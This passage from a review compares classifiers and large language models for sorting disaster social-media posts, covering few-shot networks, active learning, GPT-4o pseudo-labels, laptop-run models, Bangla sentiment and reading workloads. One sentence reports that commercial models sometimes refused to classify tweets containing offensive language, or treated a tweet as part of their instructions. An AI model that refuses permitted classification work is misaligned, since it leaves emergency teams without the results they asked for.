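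The Queensland result probably overstates how much local labels help. Its 5,414 relevant and 4,619 irrelevant tweets match the counts in CrisisLexT6, so they are very likely the same tweets. When Li and colleagues removed retweets and duplicates from that collection, only 3,236 relevant Queensland tweets remained. Alam and colleagues describe no such step, so many test tweets may have had a copy among the local training tweets. CrisisLexT6 also counts a prayer as relevant, whereas the Nepal labels required information useful for the response, so part of the loss may come from different definitions of relevance.

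It is also unclear how much adversarial training contributes. Its error has a weight of 10⁻⁸, so it hardly affects the rest of the network, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

### Ten examples

A few-shot classifier compares each new post with a handful of examples, so a team doesn't have to retrain it for each disaster. Kruspe (2019), in *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events*, trained such networks in advance on thousands of small exercises. In each exercise, the network received a few tweets about one event, usually with some unrelated tweets as counterexamples, and had to classify another tweet as about the event or not.

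Kruspe compared three designs. A matching network measures how similar the new tweet is to each example and adds up the similarities. A prototypical network averages the examples into one point and the counterexamples into another, then checks which is closer to the new tweet. The third design uses a fixed point to represent everything that isn't about the event, so it needs no counterexamples.

With ten examples, the best network reached an F1 of 0.9 at separating tweets about one disaster from random tweets. With one example, only the design that used no counterexamples did better than chance. Scores were lower when the unwanted tweets came from other disasters. In that case the matching network did better than the prototypical one, because the averages for two disasters can lie very close together.

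As with the relevance filters, such a score would be a less useful guide to performance on a live stream. If the network found 90% of the relevant tweets and wrongly flagged 10% of the others in a location query where 12.4% of tweets are relevant, only 56% of the tweets it flagged would be relevant.

Using examples instead of a written definition lets a team start filtering immediately, without first agreeing on what "relevant" means. Someone at Harnby could search for #HarnbyFlood and pick ten posts of the kind the team wants. But Kruspe tested only whether a tweet belonged to an event. Recognising rescue requests from ten examples could be much harder, because the unwanted posts would be about the same flood.

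### Letting the classifier choose what people label

If people can label posts during the event, a program can choose which ones they label, a method called active learning. The program classifies the unlabelled posts and picks those whose labels should be most useful, often the ones the classifier is least sure about. Someone labels them, the classifier trains on the new labels, and the process repeats.

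Kaufhold, Bayer and Reuter (2020), in *Rapid relevance classification of social media posts in disasters and emergencies*, built a system for emergency services around this cycle. It estimates the classifier's quality while people label posts, so they can judge when to stop, and lets users correct the classifier's mistakes later. Their evaluation of active learning was only preliminary.

Better evidence comes from *Active Learning for Identifying Disaster-Related Tweets* (Hanny, Schmidt and Resch, 2024), which compared several ways to find relevant tweets about the 2021 floods in Germany and the 2023 fires in Chile. Training on past crises followed by ten rounds of active learning gave the best results, ahead of keyword filtering and training on past crises alone.

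Active learning should help most with rare labels. In the 2021 TREC-IS test, one labelled post in 527 was a request for search and rescue, compared with about one in eight of the posts that UCD's system flagged as requests. A volunteer who labels the flagged posts would find requests nearly 70 times as fast as one who labels posts at random. The system missed most of the requests, so the volunteer should also label some posts that the system was unsure about.

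Posts chosen this way don't represent the whole stream, so a team that wants to know how common requests are, or how many the classifier misses, also has to label a random sample.

Labels from past events can still be useful once new ones arrive, though perhaps not all of them. In one version of their 2016 tests, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on the new event's labels, then kept only the past tweets it labelled correctly. Li and colleagues report that this selection worked better than keeping all the past tweets with a lower weight. The selection probably removes many tweets whose labels depended on circumstances of the old event.

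### Ten HumAID events with help from GPT-4o

A large language model can also supply the pseudo-labels. In May 2026, *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* compared this approach with older methods on ten HumAID events. The small classifiers were all built on BERTweet, a BERT-like model trained on tweets. For each event, they had 5, 10, 25 or 50 human labels per category, and the rest of the event's training tweets were treated as unlabelled. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, labelled those tweets using only the category names and short definitions.

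The most successful method, LG-CoTrain, came from Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*. It trains two classifiers, each of which decides how much the other should learn from each pseudo-label:

1. Divide the human labels into two halves and train one classifier on each half.
2. After every pass through the data, record the probability that each classifier gives to GPT-4o's label for each unlabelled tweet.
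3. For each tweet, calculate the average of these probabilities (c) and their standard deviation (v), separately for the two classifiers.
4. Reset both classifiers and train them on all of GPT-4o's labels. The first gives each tweet the weight c₂ − v₂, from the second classifier's record. The second uses c₁ + v₁, from the first one's record.
5. Update the weights after each pass.
6. Finally, train each classifier again on its half of the human labels, and average their predictions.

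If GPT-4o labels the post about Gran on the roof as an urgent request, and both classifiers give that label a steady probability of 0.9, both weight the post at 0.9 and learn from it. If GPT-4o labels it as sympathy and both give that label a steady 0.05, the post has almost no influence. If the probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The first classifier then weights the post at 0.17 (the average minus the standard deviation) and the second at 0.83 (the average plus the standard deviation). These different weights keep the two from learning the same things, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

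The table compares this method with four others. Each cell gives macro-F1, then the calibration error, where lower is better:

| Method | 5 labels per category | 10 labels | 25 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.423 / 0.206 | 0.517 / 0.222 | 0.563 / 0.247 | 0.606 / 0.256 |
| Self-training | 0.448 / 0.305 | 0.548 / 0.231 | 0.625 / 0.184 | 0.655 / 0.165 |
| AUM-ST-Mixup | 0.476 / 0.190 | 0.532 / 0.069 | 0.611 / 0.057 | 0.639 / 0.064 |
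| VerifyMatch (GPT-4o labels) | 0.463 / 0.127 | 0.549 / 0.086 | 0.616 / 0.083 | 0.644 / 0.100 |
| LG-CoTrain (GPT-4o labels) | 0.608 / 0.174 | 0.619 / 0.160 | 0.631 / 0.122 | 0.645 / 0.108 |

Four other self-training variants never had the best score on either measure. BERTweet trained on every label in an event's training set reached 0.678, with a calibration error of 0.110.

With 5 labels per category, LG-CoTrain closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between plain fine-tuning and full training. Almost all of that gain came from GPT-4o's pseudo-labels. When BERTweet supplied them instead, the method scored 0.396, below plain fine-tuning. The loss from this switch ranged from 0.145 for Hurricane Dorian to 0.336 for Hurricane Florence.

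Dependence on GPT-4o also limits the method. Using ten times as many human labels raised its score by only 0.037, probably because the classifiers mostly copy GPT-4o, which scored 0.641 on the test tweets. With 50 labels per category, self-training, which doesn't use a large model, did slightly better than this method.

### Confidence scores

The most accurate method does not always have the most reliable confidence scores. With 5 labels per category, self-training's confidence scores were off by 30 percentage points on average. *Calibrated Semi-Supervised Models for Disaster Response based on Training Dynamics* (Gupta, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) links such errors to selecting pseudo-labels by confidence, since an overconfident classifier keeps its wrong labels and trains on them.

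AUM-ST-Mixup tracks how easily the classifier learns each pseudo-labelled tweet, then blends the difficult tweets with reliable ones, mixing their representations and labels. This keeps the classifier from training on doubtful labels as if they were certain. VerifyMatch uses similar blending but starts from GPT-4o's labels and has a second model check them.

With 50 labels per category, AUM-ST-Mixup scored 0.016 lower than self-training on macro-F1 but reduced the calibration error from 0.165 to 0.064. That seems worthwhile for a team that reads only posts above a certain confidence score. Plain fine-tuning's confidence scores became less well calibrated as labels were added, even though its F1 rose.

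### What five labels per category really cost

LG-CoTrain costs about $36 per event in computing, according to the study. GPT-4o's labels for about 4,400 tweets cost roughly $12, and training takes under an hour on eight powerful graphics processors, which costs $24 or more. At the same price per tweet, GPT-4o could classify about 13,000 posts directly for $36, so training a small classifier saves money only if the team expects more posts than that. Classifying the quarter of a million tweets from Chile directly would cost about $690.

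This does not include human labour, and finding the examples takes more of it than the number of labels suggests. For Hurricane Florence, five labels in each of nine categories makes 45 tweets. But only 38 of the event's 4,384 training tweets are urgent requests, so someone labelling tweets at random would read about 580 to find five. Finding five tweets about missing people after Cyclone Idai would mean reading over 1,000.

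The researchers also adjusted the training settings for each method. This normally takes a separate set of labelled tweets, and HumAID provides 224 to 954 of them per event. A team with only 45 labels would have to use settings from past events, as Li and colleagues did for self-training, and might get lower scores.

The study tests every classifier on the event it was trained on and leaves tests across events to future work, so it doesn't show whether labels from past events would help.

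*Cross-disaster Domain Adaptation Using Co-training Variants* (Gupta, Ativo and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team, addresses that question. It combines labels from an earlier disaster with 5 to 50 labels per category from the new one, and every target event is later than its source. Co-training consistently did better than adaptation with unlabelled posts alone, though some of that advantage presumably comes from the extra labels rather than co-training.

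### The first hours

AIDR's volunteers in Pakistan labelled about 170 tweets an hour. At that speed, and with HumAID's mix of categories, a team would need about 50 minutes to find five urgent requests and more than five hours to find five reports of missing or found people. Both searches would probably take longer in a live stream.

It's also unclear who would label the posts. Li and colleagues cite surveys of emergency managers in the United States and emergency staff in Europe that found a lack of staff was one obstacle to using social media at all. Volunteers and paid workers can label more posts, but they may disagree with the rescue controller about what is urgent. Corrections that responders make while reading the queue, as in Kaufhold and colleagues' system, would fit the team's needs better and take little extra time.

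Early labels may not suit later posts. Warnings usually come first and donations later, so a classifier trained only on posts from the first night would have few examples of donations. Some labels would even become misleading, as with the post about bringing blankets to the school gym. *Batch-based active learning* (Pohl, Bouchachia and Hellwagner, 2018) presents a method for such changing streams that collects new labels as posts arrive and keeps adjusting the classifier.

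In all the tests with figures above, the training and test data each included both early and late posts. No classifier was trained on a disaster's first hours and tested on the following days, so a team that has only the first night's posts would probably get lower scores.

A classifier trained only on labels from the new event can't predict a category that hasn't appeared in those labels, and self-training won't discover it. Even a labelled category may have no unlabelled examples left for self-training. The Cyclone Idai data has only 13 training tweets about missing people, so labelling up to 25 tweets per category uses all of them.

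Balancing the categories could make this worse. Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a method by Zou and colleagues that trains on equal numbers of pseudo-labels from every category, so that common categories don't crowd out rare ones. But if nobody has yet asked for rescue, every post pseudo-labelled as a rescue request is mislabelled, and using equal numbers would give those mistakes more weight.

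Labeled posts from past disasters are useful here because they already include rescue requests and posts about missing people. With the fixed settings that Li and colleagues recommend, γ, the weight on the new event's posts, reaches only 0.3 after 300 rounds, so the past disaster still has 70% of the weight. If γ rose by 0.2 each round, it would reach 1 after five rounds and the past examples would no longer count. Pseudo-labels from a large language model can also cover a new category, because the model works from a definition and can label the first rescue request when it arrives.

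## Do large language models solve the problem?

Large language models solve part of the problem. They can sort posts about a new disaster using only written definitions of the labels, and the best ones are nearly as accurate as classifiers trained on labelled posts from the same event. But they still confuse urgent requests with other posts, and the small models that a team could run on its own computers are much less accurate.

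### Classifying from a definition

In zero-shot classification, a user gives the model a prompt that contains a post and the labels with their definitions, and asks which label fits. The model generates its answer as it would continue any other text. Sorting posts does not change its weights.

A zero-shot model avoids one of the main causes of transfer loss, because it has no labelled source events from which to learn shortcuts such as #HarnbySOS. The labels are also easy to change. If half the county has lost power, a team can change the definition of damage so that power cuts count only at hospitals and care homes. To teach a trained classifier the same rule, people would have to relabel posts. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) describes a system in which a prompted model gives each tweet one or more labels, and users can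 replace the label scheme to suit the crisis.

Rewriting the prompt doesn't always change the results much, though. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* tested three prompts with GPT-4o, from short definitions to detailed descriptions. Macro-F1 ranged only from 0.601 to 0.613, and the simplest prompt scored highest.

A model can also give an unusable answer. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models often invented labels or added explanations unless the prompt listed every label and prescribed the output format. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024) report that commercial models occasionally refused to classify a tweet because of offensive language, or treated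 the tweet as part of the instructions. These failures affected only about ten tweets per model.

### Six models on 19 disasters

The fullest baseline comes from Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*. They tested three models from OpenAI and three that anyone can download on HumAID's test set, which covers five earthquakes, seven hurricanes, three wildfires and four floods. They left out the label "other relevant information". Each model worked first from definitions alone and then with 1, 3, 5 or 10 example tweets per label. These are the macro-F1 scores:

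| Model | No examples | 1 per label | 3 per label | 5 per label | 10 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4 | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.703 | 0.734 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.661 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.543 | 0.516 | 0.521 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.562 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.504 | – |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.534 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.481 | 0.457 |

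(The dash marks a prompt that was too long for the model.)

Imran and colleagues compare these scores with an F1 of 0.78 for RoBERTa, from HumAID's original benchmarks. The comparison is loose because those benchmarks report weighted F1 and include the label that the new test left out. The gap of 0.018 is therefore weak evidence that either approach is better.

All three GPT models did best on earthquakes, with scores between 0.63 and 0.76, and worst on floods, with scores between 0.55 and 0.70. The downloadable models tended to do better on hurricanes, and one Llama model scored only 0.27 on the floods in Sri Lanka. A zero-shot model has no source events, so these differences can't come from training on the wrong disasters. They roughly indicate how hard each event is to sort. Floods may be difficult partly because of an uneven mix of labels like Kerala's. GPT-4o also did relatively badly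 on the Kerala floods in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*.

Every model did better on the 11 events in English-speaking countries than on the 8 elsewhere, though GPT-4o still reached 0.76 on those 8. HumAID contains only English tweets, so these results don't show how well the models handle other languages.

Each additional 100 characters in a tweet also lowered the odds of a correct label by about 16% for GPT-4o and 31% for Mistral, in a regression that controlled for hashtags, numbers and emojis. Hashtags in the middle of a sentence caused more errors than hashtags at the end. The effect of typing errors in the regression was too small to distinguish from chance, although the paper's summary includes a warning about them.

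### How badly do they handle urgent requests?

Imran and colleagues write in their introduction that every GPT model scored below 0.60 on urgent requests, but their table of scores by category contradicts this. In the table, GPT-4o scores between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on the number of examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scores between 0.66 and 0.74. Only GPT-3.5 falls below 0.60, and only when the prompt contains examples.

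Some scores in the table also conflict with other reported figures. Llama-3's category scores average to its reported macro-F1, as they should, but GPT-4o's nine zero-shot scores average 0.86, well above its reported 0.762. For Mistral with five examples, the score for urgent requests is 0.17 in the text and 0.70 in the table.

An independent test supports the more pessimistic version. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, GPT-4o scored 0.526 on urgent requests across the training tweets of ten HumAID events. That test was somewhat harder because it kept all ten labels, but a true score of 0.70 or more under nearly the same definitions seems unlikely.

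GPT-4o's most common mistake was to label urgent requests as "rescue, volunteering or donation effort", which it did with 24% of them. Imran and colleagues read a sample and found that the model confused general calls for donations and volunteers with relief work already under way. A post such as "Our church is collecting blankets, drop them off until 9" both describes an effort and asks for something, but HumAID allows only one label. This mistake may do a rescue controller little harm. Giving the same label to posts like the one from Mill Lane would be more serious, and the published scores don't separate the two cases.

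### Examples in the prompt and extra training

In the table above, adding examples to the prompt consistently helped only GPT-3.5, even though examples should show a model how annotators used the labels. GPT-4o's score fell slightly with each increase in the number of examples, and Mistral's fell by over 0.1. Imran and colleagues suggest that posts with the same label vary too much for a few examples to represent them, and that the smaller models may handle long prompts poorly.

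The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Han and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on all ten HumAID labels:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition-free zero-shot prompt | 41.8% | 0.343 |
| Examples picked by hand | 32.7% | 0.349 |
| Random examples, the same for every tweet | 50.5% | 0.450 |
| Labelled tweets most similar to the one being classified | 64.1% | 0.563 |
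| Further training on labelled tweets | 79.6% | 0.778 |

The first row is a low starting point partly because the prompt listed the label names without explaining them. The hand-picked examples lowered accuracy further, perhaps because they were tidier than real tweets.

The best result without training came from retrieving example tweets that shared words with the new tweet, but this approach was fragile. When the researchers instead used three examples chosen by similarity of meaning, accuracy fell to 38.2%, below the zero-shot score. Tweets about the same disaster can be very similar and still have different labels, as when one reports a collapsed building and another reports the people killed in it.

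For the last row, Han and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of training a large model. It leaves each original matrix of weights, W₀, unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here α is a fixed scaling factor. B has only r columns and A only r rows, so they contain far fewer numbers than W₀. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 32, W₀ holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Training ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

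All 19 events supplied both training and test tweets, so the 79.6% doesn't show how well the model would do in a new disaster. The 64.1% doesn't either, because a retrieved example could come from the same event as the test tweet and even be a near-copy of it. On the first night at Harnby, the nearest examples would come from other floods.

Extra training also made the model's confidence less informative. Before it, the model's average confidence was 0.98 when it was right and 0.86 when it was wrong. Afterwards, its average confidence when wrong rose to 0.97, only 0.016 lower than when it was right. A team that had people check only the low-confidence posts would miss many of the errors.

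Training can also teach a model to follow category definitions in general. Sánchez, Abeliuk and Poblete (2025) fine-tuned downloadable models on crisis tasks. They report in *Large Language Models in Crisis Informatics for Zero and Few-Shot Classification* that the resulting zero-shot and few-shot classifiers approach the performance of traditional supervised ones.

### What do the labels mean?

Scores by category suggest what a model can learn from labelled posts but not from a definition. The first column below comes from *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* and the second from Han and colleagues. The two sets of tweets overlap but aren't identical, so small differences between the columns don't matter.

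| HumAID label | GPT-4o, zero-shot | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured or dead people | 0.885 | 0.933 | 0.05 |
| Rescue, volunteering or donation effort | 0.827 | 0.885 | 0.06 |
| Displaced people and evacuations | 0.766 | 0.897 | 0.13 |
| Sympathy and support | 0.739 | 0.845 | 0.11 |
| Infrastructure and utility damage | 0.704 | 0.824 | 0.12 |
| Missing or found people | 0.698 | 0.803 | 0.11 |
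| Caution and advice | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.09 |
| Not humanitarian | 0.569 | 0.651 | 0.08 |
| Requests or urgent needs | 0.526 | 0.624 | 0.10 |
| Other relevant information | 0.276 | 0.599 | 0.32 |

The gap between the zero-shot and trained models is by far the largest for "other relevant information", the vaguest label. It essentially covers relevant posts that fit no other label. A trained model can learn how annotators applied it from thousands of their decisions, but a zero-shot model has no such examples. The other gaps are much smaller, and both models do poorly on mostly the same labels. Urgent requests are the second-hardest label for both, so the difficulty isn't specific to prompting.

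Some labels are hard to defend. Han and colleagues quote an earthquake tweet, "Not water, not electricity", whose HumAID label is "not humanitarian". GPT-4 classified it as infrastructure damage, as most responders probably would. The team also tested GPT-4 on 300 tweets from the ten most common confusions of their trained model, and it matched the human label on only 22%. They take this as evidence that the labels are ambiguous. That seems plausible, but the sample contained only hard tweets, and the test would be stronger if more people had relabelled them.

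McDaniel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash on CrisisBench, and relabeled some tweets. GPT-4o had a weighted F1 of 0.828 at judging whether a tweet is informative, compared with 0.883 for a trained RoBERTa. All three models did much worse than trained classifiers at sorting tweets by information type.

To find out why, the researchers took 75 tweets that either the dataset or Claude had labelled "affected individual". Without knowing where each label came from, they judged whether the tweet fitted the definition. They agreed with Claude on 76% of the tweets and with the dataset on 29%. All the dataset's examples of this label came from CrisisLexT26, where it also covers personal updates, but CrisisBench has a separate label for those. The label counted as correct for a personal update therefore depends on which dataset the tweet came from, which a model can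 only guess.

This doesn't explain every error. For "caution and advice", the researchers agreed with Claude on 48% of the tweets and with the dataset on 61%, so the human labels were better for that category. But it does mean that part of a trained classifier's lead comes from reproducing the labelling habits of a particular group of annotators, which helps on a benchmark with the same labels but not for a flood team that defines the label differently.

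### Models that run on a laptop

Commercial models need an internet connection, which a disaster may cut. In November 2026, *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* tested seven downloadable models with two to eight billion parameters on a laptop with eight gigabytes of graphics memory. The models were given the instructions written for the human annotators, but no examples, and classified about 77,000 HumAID tweets.

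Alibaba's Qwen3 8B had the best F1 of the seven models on every label except infrastructure damage. It scored 0.894 on injured or dead people, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.885 in the table above, but only 0.394 on urgent requests.

The small models generally found most of the requests but also flagged far too many other posts. Gemma2, the smallest, found 82% of the requests, but only 9% of the tweets it flagged were requests. HumAID contains 2,619 requests, so Gemma2 must have flagged about 24,000 tweets to find some 2,100. Its false-alarm rate, the share of other tweets that it flagged, was therefore around 29%.

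The mix of labels still affects precision for a model that never trained on past events. If Gemma2 had the same recall and false-alarm rate everywhere, its precision would be about 23% for Hurricane Maria, where requests are common, and 2% for Hurricane Florence, where they are rare.

The researchers found no explanation in the prompt. Scores did not depend on a label's position in the list or on how concise its definition was.

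#### Ranking posts by useful detail

A correct label doesn't tell a responder whether a post contains enough information to act on. For their second task, the researchers adapted ETHANE, a format that British emergency services use to report incidents, into six yes-or-no questions. For an urgent request, these ask whether the post states:

1. where people need help;
2. what kind of incident caused the need;
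3. any hazards for those bringing help;
4. how to get in or out;
5. what people need;
6. how many people need it.

The score is the number of questions answered "yes". The Mill Lane post gives a street, describes flooding, asks for a boat and mentions two neighbours, so it scores at least four. "Please help Harnby" gets one point for the place name.

Few real requests are as detailed as the Mill Lane post. Of the 1,651 tweets in the test that people had labelled as urgent requests, 63% scored zero or one, 18 tweets scored four, and none scored higher. GPT-4o assigned these reference scores. One of the researchers checked its answers for 60 tweets and agreed with 356 of the 360.

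Gemma3 4B did best at finding the detailed tweets, with these results for a cut-off of four:

| Human label | Tweets | Detailed tweets | Found by Gemma3 | Tweets passed on | Cut in workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or urgent needs | 1,651 | 18 | 16 | 97 | 94% |
| Injured or dead people | 4,236 | 382 | 355 | 2,017 | 52% |
| Infrastructure and utility damage | 6,045 | 377 | 301 | 1,241 | 79% |

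For requests, a responder would read 97 tweets instead of 1,651 and miss two of the 18 most detailed. Because there were only 18 of these, the true share found could plausibly be anywhere between 67% and 97%. The responder would have to read many more tweets if the team also wanted less detailed posts. At a cut-off of three, Gemma3 found 151 of the 159 tweets the team would want, but the responder would have to read 642.

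Qwen3 was the best at assigning labels but was more selective when ranking tweets. It selected only 844 tweets about casualties but missed 91 of the 382 detailed ones, and it missed two-thirds of the detailed tweets about infrastructure. A team that needs to avoid missing detailed reports would do better with Gemma3 for ranking.

These savings assume that the first step makes no mistakes, because the ranking test used only tweets that people had already labelled. If Gemma2 selected the requests instead, about ten other tweets would come through with every real request. The researchers plan to test the two steps together. The scoring also gives all six questions equal weight, so a post could score four without giving a location, and responders might not be able to act on it.

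The study did not measure speed either. The small prompted models that performed worse than Seeberger and colleagues' causal method also took over 100 times as long as that method to process each post.

### Feelings during Bangladesh's uprising

Most tests so far use English tweets about natural disasters. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (September 2026), Alim, Tamim and colleagues instead collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments in Bangla from July and August 2024, when protests brought down the government of Bangladesh and severe floods followed. Fourteen native speakers labelled each comment as positive, neutral or negative, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.73).

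| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt only | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt with seven examples | 76.0% |
| BanglaBERT | Training on labelled comments | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training with LoRA | 76.8% |
| Gemma-4B | Training with LoRA | 78.4% |

In this test, a prompted model slightly outperformed a conventional classifier trained on about 140,000 labelled comments from the same crisis. Adding examples to the prompt improved results, unlike in the HumAID tests. Small models did badly without extra training. Llama 3.2 3B classified 43% of comments correctly from the prompt alone, below the 48% that labelling every comment negative would have achieved.

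All the models in the table were given the news post under which each comment appeared. Without it, BanglaBERT's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 64.2%. For example, the comment "Ah, what a matter of pride!" sounds positive on its own, but it was a response to a story about a servant who had become enormously rich. Even with the post, prompted models often missed sarcasm and tended to label neutral comments as negative. One also labeled a prayer for flood victims as negative, apparently because the news post mentioned deaths. Emergency teams would want to separate such prayers from reports of harm.

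The scores above come from a random split, so the trained models had seen comments from every stage of the crisis. Alim and colleagues also trained BanglaBERT only on comments up to 5 August, the day the government fell, and tested it on later ones. Its accuracy dropped to 54% on comments from the next two weeks and 55% on those from the flood period. Other conventional classifiers lost 19 to 28 points of macro-F1 when tested the same way.

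They didn't report the prompted models' scores by period, but the published figures set a lower limit on GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on later comments. About 57% of the comments in the standard test set date from after 10 August. Even if GPT-4o-mini had labelled every earlier comment correctly, it would need 58% accuracy on the later ones to reach 76% overall. Its actual accuracy on them is probably well above that, since it probably mislabelled some earlier ones. This is indirect evidence for the main attraction of prompting, that accuracy depends less on when the labelled posts were collected.

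The result comes from only one crisis, and sentiment is a simpler scheme than information types. It doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini could pick out a request for rescue in Bangla.

### Test posts that the model may already have seen

A zero-shot score is meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar posts. But HumAID's tweets date from 2016 to 2019, and the labelled dataset has been public since 2021. The internet text used to train a model may therefore include the tweets, the labels or both, which researchers call contamination.

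There is evidence that data contamination can affect scores. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared scores on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. Models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label more often on the older datasets. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites two studies in which OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks older than the model, after adjusting for difficulty.

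Neither work tested disaster tweets. GPT-4o scored only 0.276 on "other relevant information", which suggests that it had not simply memorised HumAID's labels. It is harder to rule out that the model benefited from the thousands of articles about Hurricane Harvey in its training data, which reported details such as which Houston neighbourhoods flooded. It would have no such information about Harnby.

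The Bangladesh test is less exposed to this problem. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, so the model almost certainly had not trained on the test's comments, which date from August. For a fair test on disasters, researchers would need posts from an event after the model's training data ended. The end of free access to Twitter data has made such posts harder to collect.

### Is a prompted model better than a trained one?

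The results seem to conflict mainly because they come from different comparisons. GPT-4o scored 0.641 on ten HumAID events, below the 0.678 scored by classifiers trained on the same events, while GPT-4o-mini narrowly beat BanglaBERT. With a bare prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored less than half of what it scored after training. Model size explains much of the variation in these results, and the labels explain much of the rest. Training helps most where a label's definition leaves annotators to make their own rules, and less where a label such as "injured or dead people" has its ordinary meaning.

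Nearly all the trained classifiers in these comparisons also learned from the same events that supplied the test posts, an advantage they would not have in a new emergency. No one seems to have compared a large prompted model with a classifier trained only on other events, using the same labels and test posts. GPT-4o trailed the same-event classifiers on HumAID by 0.037, and Nguyen and colleagues found that training on other events lowered macro-F1 by up to 0.06. If that loss carried over to HumAID, the two approaches would perform about equally well, and GPT-4o would need no labelled posts.

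GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, so its scores don't show what prompting can achieve today. No published test appears to cover the strongest 2026 models on disaster posts. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* reports that GPT-4o consistently did better than two newer models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, but gives no scores for the newer two. A likely reason is that HumAID scores measure agreement with its annotators, including on tweets where a careful reader might choose another label. A stronger model could therefore interpret the post from Mill Lane better without scoring higher. Measuring any improvement would require recent posts, clearer label definitions and several people labelling each post.

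## What do the errors mean for an emergency team?

An error rate means little to a team until the team knows how many of the incoming posts are relevant. Suppose a relevance filter finds 84.4% of the relevant posts and wrongly flags 3.8% of the others. Wiegmann and colleagues' better filters performed about this well on new disasters of a familiar type. If a million posts include 100 relevant ones, the filter finds 84 of them and also flags about 38,000 irrelevant posts. A responder would have to read about 450 flagged posts for each relevant one.

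If a keyword query has already cut the stream to 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them relevant, the same filter flags 844 relevant posts and 342 irrelevant ones, a precision of 71%. That figure is too optimistic, because such low false-alarm rates come from tests on easy posts from quiet periods. On the harder posts of the 2021 TREC-IS test, UCD's system would have kept 89% of the relevant posts but also 59% of the irrelevant ones.

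| | Full stream | Pre-filtered stream, easy negatives | Pre-filtered stream, TREC-IS rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Relevant posts | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Relevant posts flagged | 84 | 844 | 890 |
| Irrelevant posts flagged | 37,996 | 342 | 5,310 |
| Relevant posts missed | 16 | 156 | 110 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 71% | 14% |

The 14% precision may be an underestimate, because pooling gave the TREC-IS test unusually many hard negatives. Precision on a real keyword stream is probably between 14% and 71%.

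The first filter multiplies the odds that a post is relevant by 22 (0.844 ÷ 0.038), which raises odds of 1 to 10,000 to only about 1 to 450. For half of the flagged posts in the full stream to be relevant, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.8% to less than 0.01%. A team would therefore gain more by narrowing the stream, for example to posts from the flooded area, than by switching to a slightly better classifier. However, the team would lose every relevant post that the narrower query doesn't match.

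### Buried posts and missed posts

False alarms take time to read and make important posts harder to find. Nobody notices a missed post at the time, but it may be an important one, like the post from Mill Lane.

Someone who reads a post every five seconds gets through 8,640 in a 12-hour shift without a break. They would expect to see about 19 of the 100 relevant posts if they read at random from those the filter flagged, compared with fewer than one if they read at random from the unfiltered million. If nobody checks the posts the filter rejects, the team will never see 16 of the relevant ones, but without a filter it would have missed nearly all 100.

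This is the main case for filtering, and the volume of posts in real disasters supports it. At five seconds per tweet, one person would need 48 hours to read the tweets that Buntain and colleagues released for an average event in 2021. People will also keep posting whether or not anyone reads their posts. A memorandum on crisis communication from the research organisation CNA notes that people use social media to ask for help during crises and increasingly expect a quick response from emergency managers.

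The case for a filter is much weaker in a small event. If Harnby produces 2,000 posts in a night, one person can read them all in under three hours, and a filter that hid 16% of the relevant posts would do more harm than good.

A team can also use the filter's scores to rank posts instead of deleting the low-scoring ones, which keeps mistakes reversible. Readers can work further down the list when fewer posts are coming in, and a controller who hears about trouble on Mill Lane can search for the street name and find the post, whatever its score.

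But when the team is busy, a low rank can have the same effect as deletion. If the Mill Lane post has 3,000 others above it, a single reader will take more than four hours to reach it. If 800 higher-ranked posts arrive every hour and the reader gets through only 720, the queue above the post keeps growing and the reader never reaches it. It would help if the software raised a post's rank the longer it waited, or if the team reserved a small part of its reading time for low-ranked posts picked at random.

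### Cut-offs set on past events

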